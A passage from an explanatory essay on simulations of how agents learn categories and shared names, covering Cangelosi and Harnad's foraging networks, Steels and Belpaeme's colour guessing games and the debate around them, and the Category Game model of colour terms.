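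The network again has five hidden units. Its inputs are the direction and five features of the nearest mushroom, plus three units for calls from other foragers. Two outputs control movement, three control eating, marking and returning, and three produce the calls EAT, MARK and RETURN. After each action, the program compares the forager's actions and calls with the correct ones and adjusts the connection weights by backpropagation to reduce the error. There are again 100 foragers, and the 20 with the most points for correct actions leave five offspring each. Offspring inherit slightly mutated copies of the weights their parent was born with, not the weights it learned.

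For the first 200 generations, the foragers learned only to eat and mark, and to make the corresponding calls. After that, they also went through a second stage, in which they had to learn when to return. Cangelosi and Harnad compared two ways of learning this. In "sensorimotor toil", a forager sees the mushroom's features and learns by trial and correction. In "symbolic theft", it hears another forager's calls without seeing the features, and learns to return to mushrooms for which the other forager calls both EAT and MARK.

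Theft worked better than toil. Across ten runs, the best 20 thieves averaged 54.7 correct returns and the best 20 toilers averaged 44.1, a gap that was very large compared with its variation from run to run (F(1,9) = 136.7). Cangelosi and Harnad then started ten new populations with 50 thieves and 50 toilers each. In fewer than ten generations, only thieves were left. Each forager had a world to itself, so thieves and toilers competed only for a place among the 20 that reproduced.

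Cangelosi and Harnad propose that learning categories by theft was the original advantage of language and set humans apart from other species. In *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2002) explain that a single description is enough to learn a category by theft, while toil takes repeated experience. The simulation does not directly test whether one description is enough, because the program corrected the thieves' actions and calls by backpropagation, just as it corrected the toilers'. The thieves' advantage was in their input. A toiler had to pick two relevant features out of five, whereas a thief received calls from a forager that had already done so. The experiment is therefore better evidence that names help by passing on the results of another forager's filtering than that a single description can teach a category.

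The result also depends on plentiful food. Cangelosi and Harnad mention unpublished student simulations in which mushrooms were scarce and a caller risked losing the mushroom to the thief. In those simulations, toil beat theft and the foragers stopped calling. When food was scarce, calling only to relatives did better than calling to everyone, much as in the corridor.

### Where the corrections came from

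The foragers in the 1998 study and the toilers in the later one acquired their categories differently. In the 1998 study, energy from eating was the only influence on which weights survived, so the payoffs produced the partition, however easy the mushrooms were to sort. In the later study, the program corrected each network towards the right action for every mushroom. Payoff acted only through selection, and offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned, so each generation got its categories from the corrections. Cangelosi and Harnad say they needed the first 200 generations to evolve and stabilise the ability to explore the grid and approach mushrooms.

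They describe toil as trial and error supervised by consequences, but the network received more information than real consequences would provide. The program corrected it whether or not it ate, while a real forager gets no feedback on the edible mushrooms it leaves. This partly brings back Harnad's problem of the teacher who already has the categories.

The foragers' shared names were also built into the design. Each forager innately emits the call that goes with the action it is about to take, and the same three output units stand for EAT, MARK and RETURN in every forager. The calls in the 1998 study started out random, and different runs settled on different ones, so that study is better evidence that a population can come to share names. The later study shows what foragers can do with shared names, but it doesn't establish whether EAT refers to a kind of mushroom or to the act of eating.

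### How learning rearranges the categories

When a forager perceives a mushroom, the activity of the forager's five hidden units can be treated as a point in a five-dimensional space. Cangelosi and Harnad located the centre of each category in this space and measured the distances between the centres. The table gives the distances for four of the six pairs. The distances for the other two, which involve "mark", are almost the same as those for the corresponding pairs with "eat".

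| Pair of categories | Before learning | After learning to eat and mark | After learning to return by toil | After learning to return by theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat and mark | 0.57 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Return and eat | 0.42 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Eat and do nothing | 0.42 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Return and do nothing | 0.54 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.61 |

Learning to eat and mark increased the distance between the two categories from 0.57 to 1.47. Cangelosi and colleagues report that the spread within the "eat" category fell from 0.32 to 0.14, and that the spread within the other three fell by similar amounts. This combination of separation and compression is categorical perception, measured here inside a network instead of through an animal's responses.

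The distances after the first stage of learning place the four categories very nearly at the corners of a square. Neighbouring categories, which differ in only one relevant feature, are about 1.03 apart. Categories at opposite corners, which differ in both, are 1.47 and 1.42 apart, close to the 1.46 diagonal of a square with sides of 1.03. The networks had in effect turned spots and stalk colour into two independent directions and removed most of the variation in the other three features.

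Comparing these networks with untrained ones shows little because, as Cangelosi and Harnad acknowledge, any systematic learning would separate categories more than random weights do. Comparing the second column with the third is more informative, because the networks in the second had already learned something. Learning to return by toil moved the "return" category slightly farther from the others and left "eat" and "mark" as far apart as before. The change therefore occurred where the foragers had acquired a new reason to tell mushrooms apart.

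An earlier experiment by Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, which Cangelosi and colleagues summarise, had a better baseline. Its networks learned to reproduce lines of different lengths before learning to sort them into short, middle and long. Reproducing the lines already spread the networks' internal patterns apart. Learning the categories then moved the patterns near a boundary away from it, which made the categories easier to separate. Tijsseling and Harnad replicated this and found no such effect when the classes were already far apart or the task was too hard. Categorical perception in these networks therefore seems to be a side effect of learning a boundary that is only weakly present in the input.

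The largest separations from "return" appear in the theft column, and Cangelosi and Harnad interpret them as language changing how the world looks, an idea associated with the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. A simpler explanation is that calls carry no irrelevant detail, so they could produce cleaner patterns without changing how any mushroom looks to the forager. Cangelosi and Harnad report zero spread within each category for thieves, because every mushroom in a category came with the same call. The theft figures therefore seem to measure responses to calls, while the toil figures measure responses to mushrooms. A fair test would show both groups the same mushrooms without calls.

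### What a few names can define

Theft depends on combining names, which limits what it can achieve. If an agent has *k* categories, and anything it meets is either in or out of each, the categories mark out at most 2^*k* cells. "Eat" and "mark" give four: things to eat only, to mark only, to do both with, and to do neither with. The thieves' "return" names the cell where both apply. The agent can also name any group of cells, such as "eat or mark, but not both", so four cells give 16 possible classes, including the class of everything and the class of nothing.

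Ten such categories would allow at most 1,024 cells. If every mushroom worth marking were also edible, "eat" and "mark" would produce three cells instead of four. Categories are most useful for making definitions when they cut across one another.

With edible and inedible alone, *k* is 1 and there are two cells, so the agent can define only four classes: the edible, the inedible, everything and nothing. This is true even if the distinction is a matter of life or death. The agent can introduce a new word for "not edible", but it cannot define "deadly" as opposed to "unpleasant", or "edible after soaking", because each would divide one of its cells. More speakers or more words would not help. The agent would need another category from elsewhere, which in practice means another purpose that the first category doesn't serve. The toxin and the regrowing mushrooms in the toil-and-theft world provide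 such purposes.

The 1998 foragers had eight possible calls, but they mainly used two and couldn't combine them. In *Evolution of Communication and Language Using Signals, Symbols, and Words* (2001), Cangelosi classifies these calls as signals rather than symbols because nothing relates one call to the other. The calls also don't meet Harnad's requirement that symbols combine.

Cangelosi also describes a world in which foragers do combine names. It contains edible mushrooms and toadstools, each in three sizes. A forager must identify an edible mushroom's size to gain from it, but only has to avoid the toadstools. After 300 generations without communication, parents begin naming mushrooms for their offspring, using one symbol from a set of two and another from a set of six. The offspring learn by copying their parents, with random errors that allow the names to change.

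In 11 of 18 runs, the population evolved a language that distinguished all four categories it needed among the six kinds of mushroom. The foragers separated the three sizes of edible mushroom but treated all toadstools as one category, because the payoffs did not reward telling toadstools apart. This is a clearer case of goal-relevant categorisation than the 1998 study, since size mattered for edible mushrooms but not for toadstools.

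In 7 of the 11 successful runs, the first symbol showed whether to approach or avoid, and the second distinguished particular mushrooms, rather like a verb with a noun. Cangelosi then tested whether the networks had learned a rule or only a list of pairs. He taught them names for a new toadstool and a new edible mushroom without correcting their choice of "verb". In 7 of 10 repetitions, the networks extended the rule to the new names.

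Cangelosi and colleagues tested the next stage, learning a name from other names alone. Their network had a 49-unit retina and learned to name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. Without input from the retina, it then learned to pair these names with new ones, such as "square" with "symmetric" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". When it was shown shapes again, it produced both the old and new names in 80 per cent of cases. In another version, the network learned "horse" and "stripes" from pictures and "zebra" from those two words combined, and could then name pictures of zebras it had never seen.

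Harnad's zebra example thus works in practice, at least on a small scale. The limit on cells still applies, because "symmetric" groups shapes the network could already tell apart and would not help it find a distinction it had missed. The experiment supports Harnad's claim that names can inherit a connection to the world, but because the shapes carried no payoff, it doesn't test whether goals have to supply that connection in the first place.

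### Foragers that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning lets a forager learn from rewards during its lifetime without a teacher. The agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. In a set of foraging games from 2025, researchers used this method to train agents that moved around a grid, saw only part of it, and had to cooperate to pick up valuable items. Each agent had its own network and learned both its actions and its messages from scratch.

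The agents also share the reward, so a speaker benefits when its partner understands a message. This removes the incentive to deceive that undermined calling in the corridor. When partners could not see each other and both saw high-scoring items, they succeeded about 85 per cent of the time with messages and 40 per cent without them.

Sharing a reward did not by itself produce a shared vocabulary. Two agents that trained only with each other succeeded in almost 99 per cent of their games, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded in fewer than 7 per cent. Each had learned to understand its partner's messages without learning to use them itself. When three agents trained together, success with a copy rose to 94 per cent, and their messages became much more alike. Agents with more than one partner seem to develop a common code because a code specific to one partner is less useful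 with another.

These games have no program supplying the right actions and no calls fixed in advance, both of which weakened the toil-and-theft study as evidence. But they also remove much of the original problem, because the agents see an item's score directly, whereas a mushroom forager has to discover which visible features indicate a good meal. The games are therefore better evidence that goals can lead agents to communicate than that goals can give them their categories.

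## Colour categories learned by discrimination and guessing games

In most of the foraging studies, the names were based on how agents already sorted things. But trying to talk about things could also change how agents sort them. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, tested this with simulated agents that learn colour categories and colour words together.

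Their practical aim was to design robots that could use a word like "red" to get another robot to pick a red object out of a scene. The robots might have to work on a distant planet, where nobody could predict which categories they would need. It is unclear, though, how naming could shape a category, since agents seem to need a category before they can name it, and to share it before they can understand each other.

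Researchers have explained how speakers come to share colour categories in three ways. Nativists think people are born with them. Empiricists think people learn them separately but end up with the same ones because they have similar eyes and surroundings. Culturalists think similar eyes and surroundings are not enough to produce shared categories, and that communication is also needed. Steels and Belpaeme built a simple model of each explanation and compared the results.

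### Ten agents and 1,269 colour chips

Most of the experiments use ten agents. Their world consists of 1,269 matte chips from the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples that anthropologists also use to study colour words. The light each chip reflects is measured at every nanometre from 380 to 800. A standard formula converts these measurements into L\* (lightness), a\* (position between green and red) and b\* (position between blue and yellow). The agents perceive colours in this CIE L\*a\*b\* space, which is designed so that the distance between two points roughly matches how different the colours look to a person. The space has three dimensions, while the one in the mushroom example had one.

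A category consists of one or more units, each with a centre somewhere in this space. A unit responds most strongly to the colour at its centre, and its response to a colour at distance *d* is

*z* = exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

where σ is 10. The response is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 at a distance of 10, and about 0.14 at a distance of 20. Each unit also has a weight between 0 and 1. The output of the category is the sum of its units' responses, each multiplied by its weight, and the agent assigns a colour to whichever category has the largest output.

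This rule partitions the space into categories. If every category has a single unit and all weights are equal, the largest output always comes from the nearest centre, so the categories are the cells of a Voronoi tessellation, as in Jäger's signalling games. Unequal weights shift the boundaries. If two centres are 40 apart and one has half the weight of the other, the boundary lies about 21.7 from the stronger centre instead of 20. A category with several units can have an irregular shape and need not be convex.

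### The discrimination game

A *context* is the set of objects present in one interaction, and the *topic* is the object that an agent must tell apart from the others or refer to. In a *discrimination game*, a single agent must find a category that fits the topic but no other object in the context.

Suppose the context contains a red, a yellow, a green and a blue chip, and the topic is the red one. An agent with one category for red and yellow and another for green and blue fails, because the category that fits the topic also fits the yellow chip. If it had a separate category for yellow, it would succeed, even though it still couldn't tell green from blue.

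The agent learns from each game as follows:

- If it succeeds, it strengthens the units of the category it used, and the units that responded most to the topic gain the most weight.
- If it has no categories yet, it creates one centred on the topic.
- If it fails and its recent success rate is below 95 per cent, it creates a new category centred on the topic.
- If it fails but its success rate is higher than that, it adds a unit centred on the topic to the category that fitted the topic best.

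After every game, all the weights decay slightly, so a category that the agent never uses successfully fades away. An unsuccessful agent therefore mostly adds categories, while a successful one mostly reshapes those it has.

How finely an agent has to divide the colours depends on the context. In an example from Steels and Belpaeme, mushroom eaters have to learn to distinguish shades of orange if edible and inedible mushrooms differ only by a fine shade. If all edible mushrooms are orange and all inedible ones are white, a coarse distinction is enough, even if the edible ones come in just as many shades. The categories an agent needs therefore depend on which colours turn up together when it has to choose, as well as on which colours exist in its environment.

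An agent also needs more categories to succeed equally often when a context contains more objects. If it has *n* equally common categories and the chips in a context are drawn independently, the chance that none of the other chips falls into the topic's category is (1 − 1/*n*) for a context of two chips and (1 − 1/*n*)³ for a context of four. To succeed 95 per cent of the time, the agent would need 20 categories for pairs and about 59 for sets of four. Steels and Belpaeme's agents had an easier task because the four chips in each context were at least 50 units apart from each other, which is about half the distance between black and white.

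Over a run of 1,000 games, the agents' average success rose to almost 100 per cent, whereas categories created at random would have given about 26 per cent. In another run, the agents learned to distinguish seven colours, and the experimenters added four more after 50 games. Success dropped, but the agents formed new categories and recovered after about two dozen further games.

Each agent played these games alone, so nothing made it choose the same categories as the others. *Category variance* measures how far apart different agents' categories are, with zero meaning identical. It was between 9.2 and 9.8 within these populations and only slightly higher, 10.1 to 11.3, between agents from separate runs. The agents had divided the colours in different ways, even though they had the same eyes, learning rule and supply of chips, and nearly all their games succeeded.

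### The guessing game

A *language game* is a scripted, repeated interaction in which agents use words and adjust them after success or failure. In the *guessing game*, a speaker and a hearer see the same context, but only the speaker knows the topic. The speaker plays a discrimination game to find a category that singles out the topic, then says the word it most strongly associates with that category. If it has no word for the category, it invents one from random syllables. The hearer looks up the category it most strongly associates with the word and points to the chip that gives that category the largest output. If this is the topic, the game succeeds. Otherwise, the speaker points to the topic.

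Each agent stores the strength of a link between a word and a category as a number from 0 to 1, and a new link starts at 0.5. After a success, both agents raise the strength of the link they used by 0.1 and lower that of its rivals by 0.1. The speaker's rival links are those from the same word to other categories, while the hearer's are those from the same category to other words. After a failure, both agents lower the strength of the link they used by 0.1.

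Suppose a hearer has two words for one category, "ba" with a strength of 0.6 and "bo" with 0.5. One successful game with "ba" changes the strengths to 0.7 and 0.4. When this agent next speaks about the category, it will say "ba", and its hearers may strengthen the word too. A slight lead therefore tends to grow until one word displaces the other throughout the population. Steels and Belpaeme compare this to ants settling on a single path because each ant adds to the scent that attracts the next.

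The games that lead agents to share words also change their categories, by altering the units that make them up. When a hearer meets an unknown word and sees the speaker point to a chip, it looks for a category that singles out the chip. If it has none, it creates one for the chip's colour. Successful communication strengthens the units that both agents used, and categories that never lead to success fade. After a failed guess, the hearer adjusts its category as well as its word. An agent can therefore lose a category that distinguishes colours well if the category doesn't help it communicate.

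Here too, the context limits what agents can learn. Suppose a speaker uses "ba" for a category centred on red, and the hearer has attached the word to a category centred on orange. If a red chip appears with a green, a blue and a white one, the hearer will pick the red chip, because it is the closest to orange. Both agents will then strengthen their links between "ba" and their own categories, although the categories differ. The hearer discovers the mismatch only when a red chip and an orange one appear together. Steels and Belpaeme mention a similar case, in which a word can mean "bright" to some agents and "yellow" to others until they meet a bright blue object.

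### What communication changes

*Communicative success* is the share of games in which the hearer picks the object the speaker meant. It rose to about 90 per cent in these experiments, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Steels and Belpaeme think it will rarely reach 100 per cent, because some chips lie close to a category boundary and two agents can put them on different sides. Category variance within a population also fell, to between 0.30 and 0.55.

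Steels and Belpaeme also tested the nativist answer. In these runs, agents inherited their categories and could not learn any. After each generation, the half that had done best at discrimination games survived, and each survivor produced one copy, which could carry a random mutation such as an added or deleted category. These agents also became good at discriminating colours and ended up with nearly identical categories.

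| How agents get their categories | Variance within a population | Variance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Each learns alone | 9.2–9.8 | 10.1–11.3 |
| They inherit them | 0.05–0.40 | 3.7–6.3 |
| They learn while communicating | 0.30–0.55 | 3.8–6.1 |

The agents that learned alone agreed very little on colour categories, even though they had the same eyes, learning rule and world, because they met different colours in a different order and many sets of categories work equally well. In the runs with inheritance, agents never exchanged a word, but they came to share categories because the descendants of a few successful agents took over the population. Common ancestry gave Cangelosi and Parisi's foragers similar calls in much the same way. In the guessing game, agents came to share categories through feedback about whether communication succeeded, rather than through shared ancestry.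 With both inheritance and the guessing game, one of many possible solutions arose by chance and spread through the population, so separate populations ended up with different categories.

The safest way to compare the figures in the table is along each row, because the measure depends on how many categories the agents have. To compare two agents, Steels and Belpaeme match each category with its closest counterpart in the other agent, add up the distances, and divide by the product of the agents' numbers of categories. If both agents have *k* categories and each category is a distance δ from its counterpart, the result is 2δ/*k*. Two agents with 20 categories each would therefore score half as much as two with 10 each, even if their categories were equally far apart. Steels and Belpaeme warn that the measure is only relative. The number of categories may explain why populations that had never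 met were closer together if their members communicated (3.8–6.1) than if they did not (10.1–11.3). Communication within one population cannot have aligned it with another, but the agents that communicated may have had more categories. Within each row, agents that learned alone differed about as much within a population as between populations, while for agents that communicated, the difference between populations was roughly ten times the difference within them.

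In another set of runs, the agents inherited their categories but learned their words, and those that communicated best survived. The agents again came to share categories. But these populations adapted slowly to new colours, needing about 20 generations to recover, whereas learners had needed about two dozen games. A learned vocabulary can also outlast its speakers. When the experimenters regularly replaced one of five agents with a newcomer that had no words or categories, the newcomers learned both from the others, and communication broke down only if replacements came too quickly.

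The chips in these experiments were spread fairly evenly across the colours, whereas in nature dull colours are common and vivid ones rare, a difference that empiricists consider important. Steels and Belpaeme therefore took 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and another 25,000 from photographs of towns. When a standard clustering method extracted 11 categories for each agent from these samples, the variance between agents was about half what it was for evenly spread colours. Natural surroundings bring the categories of solitary learners closer together, but a good deal of difference remains. The categories were also only slightly more like people's colour categories, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for categories extracted from random colours.

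The neuroscientist Thomas Wachtler, in *Interindividual variation in human color categories* (2005), calls it almost trivial that communication makes the agents' categories more alike, because nothing in the colour space resists the change and any coupling between agents would have that effect. The runs with inheritance support this, since they produced the same agreement without any words. How little information the agents needed to reach agreement is less trivial. No agent inspected another's categories. Each had only a word, a context and a gesture pointing to a chip. This also answers the puzzle about naming. Agents don't need to share a category before they name it, because they can start with different categories and correct them as they talk.

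### What the agents were rewarded for

Steels and Belpaeme explain their games with mushrooms, but eating plays no part in the simulations. The program draws each context at random, any chip in it can be the topic, and the agents are rewarded for telling chips apart regardless of which chips they are. Steels and Belpaeme acknowledge that choosing contexts and topics this way removes most of the distinction between the colours that exist and the colours that matter.

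A random discrimination game has no equivalent of the hue of 0.6 in the mushroom example, where the best action changes. The expression (1 − 1/*n*)³ depends only on the number of categories, so an agent could shift all its boundaries slightly and do just as well. By the definition used for foragers, the agents' partitions are therefore useful but not goal-relevant, except for the very general goal of distinguishing and identifying chips.

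It is therefore unsurprising that agents learning alone failed to agree. If the same ten agents had each foraged alone in a wood where mushrooms became poisonous at 0.6, each would have had its own reason to put a boundary near 0.6, and their boundaries would have matched without communication. More generally, the neuroscientist Sidney Lehky (2005) predicts in *Not all categories work the same way* that individuals will converge without communication on categories that matter to each of them, such as food and non-food, but will need communication to agree on categories that serve only to coordinate them. Steels and Belpaeme agree, and add that some categories may be so important for survival that there is no time to learn them.

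Other commentators suggested ways to reintroduce practical consequences. In *Language, ecological structure, and across-population sharing*, Bódog and colleagues (2005) proposed weighting each colour by its relevance, so that the yellow of a deadly snake would count for a lot even if agents rarely saw it. Steels and Belpaeme replied that this would be straightforward to do. The psychologist James Hampton doubted that agents would have to rely on colour alone. In *Modeling category coordination* (2005), he pointed out that an agent that needs to recognise poisonous mushrooms can also use shape, size, smell and habitat to decide where to draw the line between colours.

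Davidoff and Luzzatti (2005), in *Language impairment and colour categories*, question whether an agent could form colour categories without words. They describe patients who lost the names of colours through brain damage and could no longer sort colours, although they still saw them normally. One patient, LEW, would take a coloured sample and look for an identical one. Finding none, he reluctantly put it with the closest, then did the same with the next, and could end up with every sample in one group. He had no trouble sorting pictures of animals into British and foreign. Davidoff and Luzzatti argue that colours form a continuum with no natural breaks, which only labels can divide. The simulated agents avoid this problem because their designers gave them units with centres and a rule that the largest output wins.

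Steels and Belpaeme wondered how such patients would do at a task like selecting food. The question matters for goal-based accounts of categorisation because a payoff could also divide a continuum. Whether a mushroom nourishes or kills, for example, does not depend on its name. The guessing game can't answer the question, because its only payoffs are successful discrimination and communication.

The experiments therefore bear mainly on the third step of the four-step proposal, in which a population develops shared names for its categories. They show that agents can do this even when payoffs barely constrain the category boundaries. They don't show whether words would still move a boundary that payoffs had fixed. An agent that moved its boundary away from 0.6 to match its neighbours' usage would communicate better but might be poisoned.

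### Naming and instruction

Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, rejected this approach three years before Steels declared the grounding problem solved. In his view, the simulations have the right components but combine them wrongly. He objects that the guessing game leaves out what he considers the original advantage of language, learning new categories by instruction. Instead, agents use words to indicate one of several objects they can both already see, which is much less valuable. Pointing would do that just as well, and the agents do point whenever words fail.

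His second complaint rests on his distinction between discriminating and identifying. The game requires only a relative judgement among the things in view, whereas a forager that finds a single mushroom must make an absolute judgement, with no context to help it. When Steels and Belpaeme's agents get a category wrong, the only consequence is a failed game, while a forager can suffer worse.

Harnad also thinks colours are a poor example of categories in general. They vary along only a few dimensions, people's inborn sensory equipment strongly favours some ways of sorting them, and a description can hardly ever replace the name. Someone who has never seen a chair can learn a lot from a description of one, but "the colour of the sea" helps only those who know what colour the sea is.

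Steels and Belpaeme replied that they were not trying to explain how language evolved or how people define one category by others. But they think directing attention is a basic function of language, already present in animals' alarm calls. Words also have some advantages over pointing, since an observer can misread a gesture, and a word can work even if the hearer is standing elsewhere. Steels and Belpaeme also deny that any judgements are absolute, because every way of categorising is relative to a task; "yellow", for example, is useless for choosing among mushrooms that are all yellow.

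The design of the game partly supports each side. A speaker assigns each chip to a category using only the output for that chip, so it could also classify a chip it saw alone. The hearer has the easier task of finding which chip best fits a given category, and may pick one that it would categorise differently if it saw that chip alone. Harnad's objection therefore applies more to hearers than to speakers.

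Steels and Belpaeme illustrate the guessing game with an example that doesn't fit it well. Two people are hunting for mushrooms, and one says "don't eat the yellow ones". This advice concerns a whole kind of mushroom, whereas a speaker in the guessing game identifies one object among several. The advice will still apply tomorrow in another part of the wood, and it spares the hearer from learning by being poisoned. It is close to the instruction Harnad has in mind, and to what the thieves did in his simulation with Cangelosi. The guessing game would at best give the two people a shared meaning for "yellow", which they need before the advice can work.

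### Pointing as feedback

Paul Vogt and Andrew Smith, who also simulate the growth of vocabularies, accept the general approach but think the agents receive too much help, because the hearer in the guessing game always finds out what the speaker meant. In *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005), they point out that children receive little or no correction of this kind and learn colour words slowly. By one estimate, children need over 1,000 trials on average to learn "red", "green" and "yellow".

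Vogt and Smith prefer cross-situational learning, in which a learner hears a word in many contexts and works out what those contexts have in common. If an agent hears "ba" once with a red, a blue and a green chip present and once with a red, a white and a yellow one, "ba" probably refers to the red chip. *Investigating Social Interaction Strategies for Bootstrapping Lexicon Development* (Vogt and Coumans, 2003) describes a version of this game in which the learner counts how often it has heard each word and how often each possible meaning was present at the time, but is never told whether it has understood.

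Agents can develop a shared vocabulary in this way, but with difficulty. Vogt and Coumans found that agents did better if they received feedback or knew in advance which object the speaker was talking about. Without such help, a vocabulary could still develop if it passed from one generation to the next. In Vogt and Smith's unpublished runs, the agents' categories also differed much more than in the guessing game. Vogt and Smith count the slow learning in their model's favour because children also learn slowly.

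In their reply, Steels and Belpaeme distinguish between correcting a word and noticing that a request has failed. A mother who asks her child for a cookie and gets a doll will try again, even if she says nothing about the child's vocabulary. Steels and Belpaeme regard slow learning as a defect, because real environments are full of errors and a vocabulary that forms too slowly may never form at all. In both sides' simulations, feedback leads to faster learning and more similar categories, but the two sides disagree about how much feedback children get. This disagreement matters less for artificial agents, whose designers can let them give feedback by pointing.

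Pointing is also relevant to the problem of relying on a teacher who already has the right categories, which the toil-and-theft simulation did not fully avoid. In the guessing game, the speaker shows only which chip it meant, and the hearer has to find a category for it. The speaker's categories are no more correct than the hearer's, and it will change them in later games. No agent starts with the final categories, although the experimenters did decide that matching the speaker's choice would count as success.

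The task is harder for robots than for the simulated agents, which all receive the same list of separate chips, with stored measurements instead of camera images. Steels and his colleagues had also run guessing games on robots, including some that moved about freely. Two robots using the same program to divide a camera image into objects often drew the boundaries differently, because they saw the scene from different angles or in different light. Pointing is then less informative, because the robots may not have picked out the same objects. Steels and Frédéric Kaplan compared learning with and without feedback in robots, and found that categories formed in both cases but that, without feedback, the robots did not share them well enough to communicate.

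### Agents that see differently

The simulated agents also have identical colour vision, unlike people. Jameson objects in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that this uniformity settles much of the outcome in advance. The formula behind the L\*a\*b\* space describes an average human observer, so it fixes which kinds of light look the same to every agent. A formula based on a honeybee's eyes would have led to quite different categories. People with only two types of colour receptor instead of three confuse colours that others easily distinguish, yet they talk about colours with everyone else. Jameson expects that adding such differences to the population could change how well agents come to agree.

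Joris Bleys, a student in Steels's group, compared five populations of 20 agents with identical vision to five in which each agent's perception varied at random, with a standard deviation of 10 on each of the three dimensions. Communicative success developed the same way in both, but category variance was 3.18 in the uniform populations and 6.45 in the mixed ones. Steels and Belpaeme conclude that agents can communicate well without identical perception, as long as they are coordinated.

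The result only partly answers Jameson. Random variation makes an agent's colours less accurate or shifts them, but it doesn't remove a dimension, as colour blindness does. If the chips in each context were again at least 50 units apart, variation of about 10 would seldom lead an agent to confuse two of them. The experiment also weakens the link between communicating well and sharing categories, since variance doubled with no loss of success. Agents can agree more easily on which object a word refers to than on the category behind it.

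In the simulations, agents within a population have nearly the same colour categories, while separate populations differ widely. Webster and Kay (2005), in *Variations in color naming within and across populations*, find almost the opposite in people. Speakers of one language vary greatly in which colours they consider the best examples of a word. The wavelengths they choose as pure green span more than 80 nanometres, so one person's green can be another's yellow or blue. But the average choices of each language's speakers lie close to those of other languages.

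Averages always vary less than individuals, so this contrast is partly due to averaging. Webster and Kay also make a fairer comparison, between the average choices for real languages and those for groups of speakers drawn at random from different languages. If language had no influence, the two sets of averages should vary about equally. For hue, the averages for real languages varied 1.8 to 3.2 times as much, depending on the colour. Language therefore seems to matter for people too, though far less than for the simulated agents.

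Steels and Belpaeme accept these findings and narrow their claim. They now expect close agreement only among people who repeatedly talk to each other about colours, such as a family, a school class, or a team of architects and builders. They acknowledge that almost no data existed on how such groups coordinate their colour words.

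## The Category Game and the colour terms of human languages

The Category Game, a simpler model than the guessing game, addresses two questions that the guessing game leaves unanswered: why separate languages have similar colour words, and why many languages have only about ten basic ones although people can tell apart a vast number of hues. The physicists Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto introduced it in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*. They point out that in earlier models, sharper eyesight led to more words.

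### Splitting and naming

In the Category Game, every stimulus is a number between 0 and 1, which can stand for a hue. Each agent begins with the whole interval as one category and has no words. As in the guessing game, a speaker and a hearer see the same stimuli, at least two, one of which is the topic. Stimuli in the same game are never closer together than a minimum distance, *d*, which represents the limit of the agents' eyesight. The game then goes as follows:

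1. If the topic shares a category with another stimulus, the speaker splits the category halfway between them. Each part keeps the old category's words and gets a new one.
2. The speaker says the word that last succeeded for the topic's category. If none has, it says the word it invented when it created the category.
3. The hearer points to a stimulus in a category that has this word, choosing at random if there are several. If there are none, the game fails.
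4. The speaker points to the topic, and the hearer splits its own category if it has not yet separated the topic from the other stimuli.
5. After a failure, the hearer adds the word to its category for the topic. After a success, both agents delete every other word for that category.

Suppose agents A and B see stimuli at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, two at a time. A speaks in every game except the third, in which B speaks to another agent.

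| Game | Topic | Other stimulus | What happens | B's categories and words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A splits at 0.4 and says "bo". B doesn't know the word, so A points. | 0–0.4: di; 0.4–1: du, bo |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A says "bo", and B points to 0.5. | 0–0.4: di; 0.4–1: bo |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | B splits at 0.6 and says "ki", which its partner doesn't know. | 0–0.4: di; 0.4–0.6: bo, ki; 0.6–1: bo, ke |
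| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A says "bo", and B points to 0.5. | 0–0.4: di; 0.4–0.6: bo; 0.6–1: bo, ke |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A says "bo", and B points to 0.7. | 0–0.4: di; 0.4–0.6: bo; 0.6–1: bo |

B can now tell 0.5 from 0.7 but calls both "bo". In Puglisi and colleagues' terms, B has three *perceptual categories* and two *linguistic categories*. A linguistic category is a group of neighbouring perceptual categories with the same name. If 0.5 and 0.7 appear together again, B will say "bo", and a hearer who uses the word for both will have to guess which one B means.

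### How words cross boundaries

Two agents who only played each other would always have the same boundaries, because they would split the same categories in the same places. In a larger population, agents see different stimuli with different partners, so their boundaries differ. In simulations with 100 agents, the overlap between agents' perceptual categories settled at 60 to 70 per cent, where 100 per cent means identical. Yet in most runs more than 90 per cent of games succeeded.

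Puglisi and colleagues explain the difference by "word contagion". Suppose A switches from "ba" to "bo" at 0.4, while another agent, C, switches at 0.45. When A calls a stimulus at 0.42 "bo", C doesn't understand and adds "bo" as a second word for its whole category from 0 to 0.45. If A does so again, C understands, deletes "ba", and uses "bo" on both sides of its boundary. A successful use of "ba" in the meantime would have removed "bo" instead. Contagion is rare where two agents' boundaries nearly coincide, because few stimuli fall into the gap. Names therefore tend to spread across boundaries on which agents disagree and stop at those on which they agree. The overlap for boundaries between different words alone was above 90 per cent.

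Contagion also keeps vocabularies small. An agent ends up with between 1/*d* and 2/*d* perceptual categories, or 100 to 200 if *d* is 0.01. The number of linguistic categories rises at first, then falls and settles at a level that hardly changes as *d* gets smaller.

Words in this model keep merging until only one is left, but the merging becomes extremely slow. The vocabulary barely changes between about 10,000 and 1,000,000 games per agent. At 27 conversations about colour a day, a person would reach the start of this period in a year and its end in a century. The model therefore explains small vocabularies by the slowing of merging, not by any advantage of ten words over three.

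Contreras Kallens, Dale and Smaldino (2018), in *Cultural Evolution of Categorization*, suspect that the gap between many perceptual categories and few linguistic ones is an artefact of the rules, which let agents delete words but never remove perceptual boundaries. But agents that could remove boundaries would soon need them back, because the game requires them to separate any two stimuli more than *d* apart. A more serious difficulty is that the perceptual categories mostly reflect how finely the agents can distinguish stimuli. If a category is a range of stimuli that an agent treats alike, the linguistic categories fit that definition better, at least when the agents talk.

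### Adding human eyesight

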